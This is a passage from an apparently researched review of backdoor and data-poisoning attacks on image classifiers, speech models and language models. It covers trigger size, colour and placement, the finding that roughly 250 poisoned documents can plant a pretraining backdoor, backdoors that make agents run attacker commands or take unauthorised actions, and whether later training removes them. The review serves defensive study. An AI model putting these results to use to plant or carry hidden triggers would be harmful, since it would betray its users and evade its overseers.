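Small changes in trigger size could determine whether the attack worked. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs poisoned and a black patch in the bottom right corner, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised ResNet's attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. With the patch in the top right corner, enlarging it raised GoogLeNet's rate from around 10% to more than 80%. On MNIST, AlexNet's rate stayed at around 10% with a white patch of 4% or 6%, but reached as much as 80% with one of 8%. A rate of 10% probably means that the backdoor failed completely, because the test included pictures that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of each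 dataset.

Abad and colleagues conclude that patch size contributes more to success than the poisoning rate does. The comparison is roughly even, since both the area of the patch and the poisoning rate grew fourfold from the lowest setting to the highest. With a 4% patch in the middle of the TinyImageNet pictures, more poisoned examples clearly helped, but with a large patch the poisoning rate hardly mattered. Part of the reason is that the large patch had already brought success close to its maximum. The researchers also based the conclusion on comparing charts and did not estimate how much of the variation each factor explains. (The two factors can partly replace each other, a trade-off that has its own mathematics.)

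A trigger that covers the whole picture can still be weak. Abad and colleagues tested two such attacks: SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture, and WaNet, which slightly warps the picture. At a poisoning rate of 2%, SSBA reached at most 90% and WaNet at most 59%, compared with 99% for a patch. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. These triggers change far more pixels than a patch, but they change each one only a little and do not repeat a fixed pattern of colours.

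### How much of this is due to frozen layers?

Abad and colleagues started with networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs and froze most of their layers, so the networks could barely adapt to the trigger. In ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, the researchers trained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

A network with frozen filters cannot build a new detector for the patch. Its last layer has to rely on whatever trace the patch leaves in features learned for other purposes, and a very small patch may leave almost none. The audio language models of Fortier and colleagues had a similar difficulty when their encoder stayed clean.

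When Abad and colleagues froze every layer of AlexNet except the last, the attack success rate was close to 0%. They then unfroze the network step by step, and the backdoor began to work once all three of the final, fully connected layers could learn. They conclude from this that backdoors are easier to plant when a model trains from scratch. The single-pixel triggers of Gu and colleagues are consistent with that, since they worked almost every time in a network whose layers were all trained, but that attack also used a much higher poisoning rate.

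Size still matters when the whole network can learn, provided that the attacker has few examples. In a master's thesis, Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, trained three image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 at its original size of 32 by 32 pixels. The triggers were squares of random colours. With only ten poisoned pictures among 50,000 and the square in the middle, one of the networks gave these results after 30 epochs:

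| Width of the square | Share of the picture covered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 6% | 26.5% |
| 11 pixels | 12% | 60.3% |
| 14 pixels | 19% | 81.0% |
| 17 pixels | 28% | 89.9% |

The attack was quite successful at every trigger size when 50 or more pictures (0.1% of the training set) were poisoned. The finding that size matters more than the poisoning rate may therefore not apply to networks trained in full.

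### Position, colour and architecture

The best position for a patch depended on the dataset and the patch's size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that patches smaller than 8% worked about equally well in any corner but usually worse in the middle, where the digit or object is. At 8%, position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, patches worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. The researchers suggest that objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred. This may explain why a patch in the middle interferes less, but not why patches in the corners failed.

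In Koffas's experiments, the best position for a trigger also depended on its size. For one of the networks trained from scratch, the 8-pixel square worked worst in the middle, with an average success rate of 61% compared with 64% in the corners. The 17-pixel square worked best in the middle, with 95% compared with 87% in the corners.

Shape also mattered. A strip two pixels high and 32 wide has the same area as the 8×8 square, but in the middle of the picture it succeeded 76% of the time on average. Koffas suggests this is because a long strip affects more of the first layer's outputs. A 3×3 filter overlaps the square in (8 + 2) × (8 + 2) = 100 positions and the strip in (2 + 2) × (32 + 2) = 136. For the largest triggers, the two counts are nearly equal, at 361 and 373, and the gap in success also narrowed.

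The effect of a patch's colour depends on the image around it. The corners of MNIST images are black, and a white patch worked well there while a black one worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that the attack's success rate against GoogLeNet rose from 10% with a small black patch to almost 90% with a white one, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The white patch was also in a different corner, but white did better than black in the same corner too.

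A medium green, picked at random by the researchers, often worked where black and white failed. It was the only colour that worked for most networks with small patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the corners of TinyImageNet pictures, an 8% green patch had a success rate of up to 40%, while most other corner patches stayed around 0%. This may be because photographs contain many small black and white areas, such as shadows and reflections, but few squares of one particular green. If so, a colour works better partly because it is rare, as with trigger words.

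Among the four networks, VGG was usually the most vulnerable and AlexNet the least. Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's vulnerability to its size, since a larger network can store more patterns from a few examples. The results of Cinà and colleagues for the two sizes of ResNet agree with this explanation. It is less convincing for VGG, however, because most of VGG's weights were frozen and could not store anything new, and its final layers are very similar to AlexNet's. The two networks differ in where they apply dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Abad and colleagues suspect that this difference helps to protect AlexNet, but they did not test it.

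### Trigger sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words

Dai and Chen (2019) tested trigger sentences of different lengths in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. The shortest trigger was a statement that the writer had watched "this 3D movie", and the longer ones added with whom, when and where. They inserted the trigger at a random place in 50 to 500 negative reviews, labelled these as positive, and averaged the results of five runs.

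| Poisoning rate | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 3% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the first five extra words raised the success rate by 15 percentage points and the next five raised it by 6. At rates of 3% and above, length no longer made a consistent difference. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the 84.5% that the model reached without poisoning. The lowest success rates probably overstate the attack's effect, since even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some negative reviews. Dai and Chen also used only one sentence of each length, so the particular words they added may have mattered as much as the number of words.

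Whether a longer trigger helps depends on how the model combines words. One of the text classifiers in Koffas's thesis averages the embeddings of all 250 words in a review. If each trigger word raises the score for "positive" by 2 after averaging, five words raise it by 10. In the experiment, which used 75 poisoned reviews out of 25,000, the success rate rose from 31% with one trigger word in the middle of the review to 48%, 57%, 67% and 75% with two, three, four and five words.

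A second classifier uses max pooling, so only the strongest response counts. If one trigger word already produces a response of 2, adding four more such words leaves the maximum at 2. The attack's success rate was almost the same for every trigger length.

More recent studies also report that longer triggers work better in large language models. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) tested lengths of 2, 4 and 8, and success rose to nearly 100% at 8. However, the researchers optimised these triggers using another model, and a longer trigger gives the optimisation more to adjust. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) used random sequences of 20 to 80 tokens to make a reasoning model skip its reasoning, and success generally increased with length. Long triggers are not always necessary, since a single invented word was enough for the robot planners of Al Nahian and colleagues.

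### Ultrasonic tones

An inaudible trigger can last as long as the recording without anyone noticing, so its duration is easy to vary. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) added a tone of 21,000 hertz, just above the range of human hearing, to one-second recordings of spoken commands. They varied the tone's length from 20 milliseconds to one second. They placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the recording, or split it into five equal pulses spread throughout. They tested two convolutional networks and an LSTM with attention, and trained each model 15 times.

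The attack success rate rose roughly linearly with the duration of the tone, especially when the rate was not already high. Against the convolutional networks, long tones had a high success rate with only 20 poisoned recordings, whereas short tones did poorly with 20 and much better with 80. Eighty recordings were 0.59% of the training data in the ten-command version of the dataset and 0.21% in the 30-command version. With at least 200 poisoned recordings, even a 20-millisecond tone worked almost every time.

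Koffas and colleagues explain that a longer tone affects more of the windows in which the software measures frequencies. Each window lasted 25 milliseconds, and a new one began every 10. A tone of d milliseconds overlaps about (d + 25) / 10 windows, which averages 4.5 for a 20-millisecond tone and 10.5 for an 80-millisecond tone. A tone that lasts the full second overlaps all of them.

The same calculation shows why splitting a short tone can help. Five pulses of 4 milliseconds last 20 milliseconds in total, but each touches about 2.9 windows, making 14.5 altogether, three times as many as the unbroken tone. Split tones did clearly better than continuous ones in the smaller convolutional network and the LSTM, but had an advantage in the larger convolutional network only at 20 milliseconds. Koffas and colleagues report that short, split tones could succeed more than 99% of the time with less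 than 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

In the convolutional networks, position mattered for short tones but hardly at all for long ones. The middle was the worst position for attacking the smaller network, probably because the tone overlapped with the spoken word there. The LSTM was harder to attack overall, and the attack worked best with a continuous tone at the end. The LSTM's attention did not pick out a 20-millisecond tone even after training on 200 poisoned recordings.

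A test with a phone showed that a longer trigger does not make up for being too quiet. The researchers put the smaller convolutional network, which had learned the full one-second tone from 80 recordings, into an Android app and played the tone through loudspeakers. The tone set off the backdoor only when nobody was speaking, because it was quieter than a normal voice. With a laptop's speaker, the success rate was high only when the phone was right beside it. With home cinema speakers, it stayed above 80% up to a metre away. The attack also needs a system that records frequencies as high as 21,000 hertz, but speech recognition systems commonly take 16,000 measurements per second, which captures nothing above 8,000 hertz.

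### When a larger patch does worse

Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, found a case in which a larger patch did much worse. They attacked systems that locate cars in three dimensions by combining a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to scattered points. The attacker puts a sticker of one colour on a car so that the system draws too small a box around it. The results for one such system were:

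| Width of the patch in training | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 15% | 95.3% |
| 15 pixels | 20% | 91.5% |
| 20 pixels | 15% | 62.4% |
| 20 pixels | 20% | 84.0% |

The system uses the camera's information only where a LiDAR point falls, so most of the patch never reaches the part that detects cars. Usually 25 to 35 of the smaller patch's 225 pixels reached it, compared with 38 to 55 of the larger patch's 400. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that the larger patch's wider range makes the trigger less consistent from one picture to the next, and so harder for the model to learn.

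Inconsistency can make a trigger less effective, but these numbers are weak evidence that it caused the drop. The range is wider for the larger patch mainly because more pixels get through. Relative to its midpoint, the range is 33% for the smaller patch and 37% for the larger one. The choice of which pictures to poison also had an effect of similar size. With a 15-pixel patch and a poisoning rate of 15%, success varied from 60.6% to 95.3% depending on how many pixels got through in the poisoned pictures.

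Enlarging the patch after training did help the attack. A model trained with a 15-pixel patch drew too small a box for 90.1% of cars with a 10-pixel patch and for 97.4% with a 30-pixel one, so the attack evidently did not require the exact patch used in training. Because the patch was a single colour, enlarging it gave the model more pixels that looked the same. In a version of the attack that makes cars disappear from the system's output, however, a larger patch slightly lowered the success rate.

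Adding more cues to a trigger does not necessarily make it work better. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested models that control robots from pictures and instructions, and found that a trigger in the text alone worked better than one in both the text and the picture.

### Patches that hide the object

A large patch can also make an attack look stronger than it is by covering the object. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash pasted patches at random places on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Their poisoned training pictures showed no patch, but they had altered the pixels slightly so that a network's internal features resembled those of a patched picture. The trained classifier had to choose between two classes.

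| Width of the patch | Share of the picture covered | Accuracy on pictures with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 0.4% | 63.0% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| 60 pixels | 7.2% | 11.8% |

Lower accuracy means a more successful attack, and accuracy was by far the lowest with the largest patch. Some of that drop may have a cause other than the backdoor, because a bigger patch may hide the main object in some positions, as Saha and colleagues point out. Testing a model without a backdoor on the same patched pictures would separate the two effects. With the 30-pixel patch, such a model still classified 98.7% correctly, so nearly all of the drop to 43.7% came from the backdoor. The comparison of sizes doesn't include this figure for the 60-pixel patch.

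Hiding the object matters less when there are many classes and the attack succeeds only if the network outputs one particular class. The largest square in Koffas's experiment covered more than a quarter of the picture, but hiding the object gives no particular reason to expect the network to output "horse", the target class.

### When success is already near its maximum

Many experiments show no effect of size because even their smallest trigger works almost every time. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) tested systems that find objects in pictures from a written description. When the attack was meant to make the system miss objects, all three methods succeeded 100% of the time at every trigger size. When it was meant to make the system mislabel them, larger triggers generally worked better, and even the most robust method's success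 rate fell to 75% with the smallest trigger.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that an attack on a model that describes pictures worked with patches from 15 to 30 pixels wide in every position tested. Size may still matter when fewer pictures are poisoned. In Koffas's thesis, the squares all worked well with 50 poisoned pictures, but their success rates differed by more than 60 percentage points with ten.

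## How often must the trigger appear in the training data?

Researchers count poisoned examples either as a share of the training set, called the poisoning rate, or as an absolute number. The same rate means many more examples in a larger dataset. A poisoning rate of 0.5% means 250 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, but about 770,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each in a text collection of 260 billion tokens. Larger training sets therefore make an attack much more work if it needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples.

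### Poisoning rates in a fixed dataset

For years, most studies reported the share of the training data that was poisoned. In 2021, Li and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different poisoning rates, and four of them came close to 100% success when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Some powerful attacks, including the Dynamic attack, could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

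Newer papers often still report the share of the training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which studies models that write code for chip design, reports an average attack success rate of 45.5% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 97.0% at 10%. If the dataset stays the same size, raising the share tenfold also raises the number tenfold, so this comparison cannot show which of the two matters. The same is true of the poisoning rates that Abad and colleagues compared.

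The percentage of poisoned data can also mislead if the reader doesn't know whether it refers to the target class or the whole dataset. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) put a trigger on 30 of the 101 training clips that showed someone applying eye make-up. The 30 clips were 30% of the target class but only 0.3% of the whole dataset, which had 101 classes.

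In that study, the attack success rate was above 60% when the researchers poisoned between 20% and 70% of the clips in the target class. It dropped sharply outside that range and was close to zero when they poisoned every clip in the class.

The likely cause is the kind of trigger. Zhao and colleagues had optimised their patch on a network trained on benign videos, so that the patch already looked like the target class to that network. They suspect that a model trained with hardly any benign clips of the class never learns the features that the patch imitates, and relies instead on something more conspicuous in the poisoned clips. This could be the faint noise they had added to those clips to obscure their natural features. The triggered test clips did not contain the noise, which would explain the drop. The researchers did not test this explanation. The drop may not occur with an ordinary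 patch, which doesn't depend on features of the target class.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the older clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues on several datasets, each time poisoning 30% of the target class. It succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 43.7% on CIFAR-100. That 30% was 1,500 pictures in CIFAR-10 but only 150 in CIFAR-100, which divides the same total number of pictures into 100 classes instead of ten. The larger number of classes may also have made the attack harder, so this is only weak evidence that the absolute number of poisoned pictures matters.

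### 250 documents

A better test keeps the number of poisoned examples constant while the amount of benign data grows. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported such a test in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models they had pretrained from scratch. Earlier pretraining studies had assumed that the attacker controls a share of the text, such as 0.1%.

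The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the most from a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

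Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, using poisoned documents that began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. This behaviour is fairly harmless and can be measured during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is high for random text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

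The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published curves showing when the backdoor appeared. The last two columns below give approximate readings from the curves for 250 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Progress through training when the effect began | Increase in perplexity late in training |
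|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The largest model read more than 20 times as much benign text as the smallest, and the attack worked at least as well on it. With 500 poisoned documents, the attack's effect rose together in all four model sizes, starting about a quarter of the way through training, after about 125 of those documents. With 250, the two largest models also began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125. The attack with 100 documents probably failed because training ended just before the backdoor would have appeared.

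In the main comparison, model size and the amount of benign text grew together. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could have offset any dilution from the extra text. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text kept model size fixed, and the backdoor again appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. However, these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes.

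### Why extra benign text dilutes the poison so little

In the logistic model, doubling the benign data halved the average update to the trigger's weight, u, which doubled the number of training steps needed. But a language model usually trains on its pretraining text about once, so doubling the text also doubles the number of steps it trains for.

Suppose each step uses a batch of 100 examples and a step size of 10. A batch with one poisoned example raises u by

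10 × (1 − p) / 100 = 0.1 × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the target output for a triggered input. A batch without poison leaves u unchanged. If p starts at 0.02, it takes about 49 poisoned examples to reach one half, whether they are spread over a thousand batches or a million.

The number depends on the step size. At a step size of 5, the model needs about 97 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found a similar dependence when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples to answer in German after a trigger. When they made the learning rate, which sets the step size, 16 times larger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The logistic model correctly predicts a drop, but a sixteenfold one rather than the observed 4.5-fold.

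### Language switching and crowded batches

Gibberish is an unusual target output because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a saved copy halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger worked about equally often in runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though runs with lower poisoning rates had also trained on much more benign text.

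In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and used the same learning rate for all three. Four batches of only poisoned examples were enough for a high success rate at each point. The amount of benign text the model had already been trained on made little difference.

When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each affected batch, the attack needed more of them in total. With batches of 1,024 examples, 1,024 poisoned examples influence about ten updates of the weights if they make up 10% of each affected batch, but only two if they make up half. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but leave this hypothesis for others to test.

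In the logistic model, crowding would not weaken the attack, because 500 poisoned examples in a batch push u about 500 times as hard as one. But optimisers such as AdamW divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a batch with far more poison doesn't move the weight proportionally further. This could explain why crowded batches work less well. Small batches are not always better for the attack, though. Clarke and colleagues found a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples for their number lists using batches of 128, and smaller batches produced no backdoor. Crowding should matter little for an attacker whose 250 documents are scattered among millions of others.

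### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they carried a trigger. The total number of examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, and the success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. The same was true of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for more than 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

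In the Llama experiment, the dataset had one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for each poisoned example. Only the number of ordinary instructions varied independently of the number of poisoned examples. Ordinary instructions have little in common with the poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer added thousands of extra refusals.

The researchers also searched for a formula that fits the Llama results:

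attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number grows extremely slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. But other formulas could fit equally well, and the result can change when the search includes different data or mathematical operations, so it would be unwise to extend the formula to datasets of billions of examples.

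*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) reports a similar result over a smaller range of dataset sizes. It used 100 poisoned examples to make models reveal parts of their private fine-tuning data. As the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, the share of data that an attacker could extract almost word for word stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% for one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% for another. Without poisoning, it was below 2%.

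### When the amount of benign data does matter

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Once the system date reached a chosen year, their backdoor made an agent add an unauthorised action to the one the user had requested. Each poisoned conversation had a benign counterpart with an earlier date. The researchers considered the backdoor installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered cases.

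The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the data were poisoned. With about 1,000 or more, it was common, and there was no steady trend across poisoning rates. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with the same data had almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

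Backdoors stayed hidden more often when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones. Of the 36 models with an installed backdoor trained on such data, 31 performed the unauthorised action in at most 2% of cases without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models did. Most of these 27 models' training data showed the unauthorised action, so training did less to link that action to the date.

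When an attack uses no trigger, its success can depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mix of benign answers and ordinary-looking answers written by another model that had been told to love Catholicism. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 benign answers was as effective as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which was also 40% poisoned.

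Draganov and colleagues contrast this with the results of Souly and colleagues. The logistic model can account for both, since without a trigger feature its output settled at the fraction of stop signs that were poisoned. Similarly, when a preference is supposed to appear everywhere, each benign answer to an ordinary question trains the model against it, and a trigger removes most of that opposing effect.

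### A backdoor that runs commands

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues did not establish that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour. The small pretraining attack produced only gibberish, and the largest model was much smaller than the leading ones, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic raises the same doubts about larger models and more complex behaviours.

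*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more demanding behaviour, in which command-line agents download and run the attacker's code. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

The success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model is the share of test prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 answers. The researchers argue that this measure is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. They also report the average for a single attempt. One trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on certain computers, and the other was a rare string of symbols.

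| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If each attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, at least one of 32 attempts would produce it for 1 − 0.982³² = 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or models.

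Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoning rate, so the increase from top to bottom cannot come from differences in the data. It suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to this attack, but results varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the three models with 1.7 billion parameters scored between 24.4% and 83.5%.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training text contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, some 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The researchers also tried smaller numbers, with a single run for each setting. The results for the rare string, again counting any of 32 attempts, were:

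| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers.

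These runs do not show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack did far better on the model with 1.7 billion parameters than on the one with 4 billion, which had a lower poisoning rate, so the share seems to matter more. But when the smaller model trained on ten times as many poisoned documents, at a rate of 0.1%, its average was only 4.0%. Results evidently vary too much by chance for single runs to answer the question.

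The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. With a different style of document and the same 0.1% poisoning rate, the file-path trigger reached only 3.2% in the largest model. If the content of the examples makes this much difference, no single minimum can hold for all attacks.

Souly and colleagues also looked for gibberish directly after pretraining, whereas the command had to persist through several further stages of training and then appear in a conversation format that did not occur in the poisoned documents. Either the harder behaviour or the longer training could explain why 250 documents failed here.

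### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers use human feedback to train language models to give the kind of answers people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Usually, a second network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who contributes comparisons can pick the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a trigger.

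Studies report that this stage requires a much larger share of poisoned data than pretraining does. *GREAT* (2025) puts the share at 1% to 5%, citing several earlier studies. In one of these, Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests of any kind. The share may be larger partly because the backdoor has to pass through the reward model before it reaches the language model.

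Other studies found lower figures. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that needed 0.5% of the data with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. It also cites work that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the preferences. These figures are all shares, so they can't be compared with the 250 documents unless we know the size of each dataset.

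Poisoning a large share of the training data does not guarantee a successful attack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons in direct preference optimisation to make two models express negative views of AI. After training, the models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But the attack had only limited success when the models wrote their own answers.

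The loss function offers a possible explanation. For a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, it is

−ln σ(β [ln(π(c)/π₀(c)) − ln(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives to an answer before and after training, β is a constant, and σ is the function that turned scores into probabilities in the logistic model. Suppose β is 1, the probability of c stays at 0.001, and that of r falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The loss then drops from 0.69 to 0.01, although the model is no more likely to write c than before. It has learned to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative without learning to produce it.

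### Does later benign training remove the backdoor?

After planting the German backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training on benign text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate declined slowly. In one test, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further reduction took longer. How fast it fell also depended on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned data, even when the backdoor had initially worked almost every time. They tested too few distributions to find a rule.

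In the fine-tuning experiments with Llama, the success rate fell further, to nearly zero, when all the poisoned examples came at the beginning and enough benign ones followed. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly throughout training. Putting them at the end also worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed if the learning rate had shrunk almost to zero by then.

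The order of the examples also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, after thousands of benign ones. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the benign training had moved the weights to where the backdoor was harder to learn. The amount of benign data can therefore matter, even if its effect is small when the two kinds of example are mixed.

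Benign examples that contradict the target output remove a backdoor much faster than ordinary text does. Souly and colleagues trained models backdoored to write German on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples lowered the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 lowered it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, because they changed the model's general tendency to write German. A developer who doesn't know the target output cannot choose examples so precisely.

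Preference training can also deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. Direct preference optimisation on benign comparisons then deactivated it.

The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived the same kind of training. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after direct preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Immediately after pretraining, the average was 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Benign fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor more effective. The researchers suggest that the later training taught the model to use tools but did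 not correct what it had learned about the trigger from the poisoned documents.

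## Can a larger trigger make up for fewer poisoned examples?

A larger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned examples, within limits. How much larger it has to be depends on whether the model can learn a detector for it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the trade-off for a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong if the classifier is linear, or about three times as strong if it has a trigger detector.

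### Three clusters of data

The benign data form two equally large, bell-shaped clouds of points, the source class with the label +1 and the target class with the label −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction v, and changes their labels to −1. They form a third, much smaller cluster. (Here π is a fraction and has nothing to do with 3.14. The source class makes up half of the data, so the poisoning rate for the whole training set is π/2.)

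S is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to the centre of either one, in standard deviations of the benign data. With S = 1.5, the best possible classifier is right 93.3% of the time. T converts the trigger's length into standard deviations, and T = 1 means α is already in those units. The trigger is at right angles to the line between the two classes, so it doesn't affect the predictions of a model trained without poison.

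The classifier calculates a score

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and chooses the source class if the score is positive and the target class if it is negative. The first term is linear. The second is a neuron that measures how far the input extends in the direction u and squares the result. Training finds the w, β and c with the smallest average squared difference between score and label, given unlimited data.

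### The linear model

If β is fixed at zero, only the linear part remains. Without poison, the score at the centre of the source class is S²/(1 + S²), or 0.69. Poisoned examples are labelled −1, so the model's error on a typical one is −1.69.

Let t be an input's position along the trigger direction, which is 0 on average for benign examples and α for poisoned ones. Least squares gives t a weight equal to its covariance with the error, divided by its variance. Since the poisoned examples make up π/2 of the data, the covariance is −1.69 × πα/2. The variance is 1 from the ordinary spread of the data, plus about πα²/2 from the poisoned cluster. The weight on t is therefore

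−1.69 × (πα/2) / (1 + πα²/2)

At test time, the trigger moves an input by α, so it changes the score by α times this weight:

−1.69 × r / (1 + r), where r = πα²/2

The trigger strength α affects r twice, once in training and once in the attack. To keep r constant as π shrinks, α² has to grow as 1/π, so α grows as π^(−1/2).

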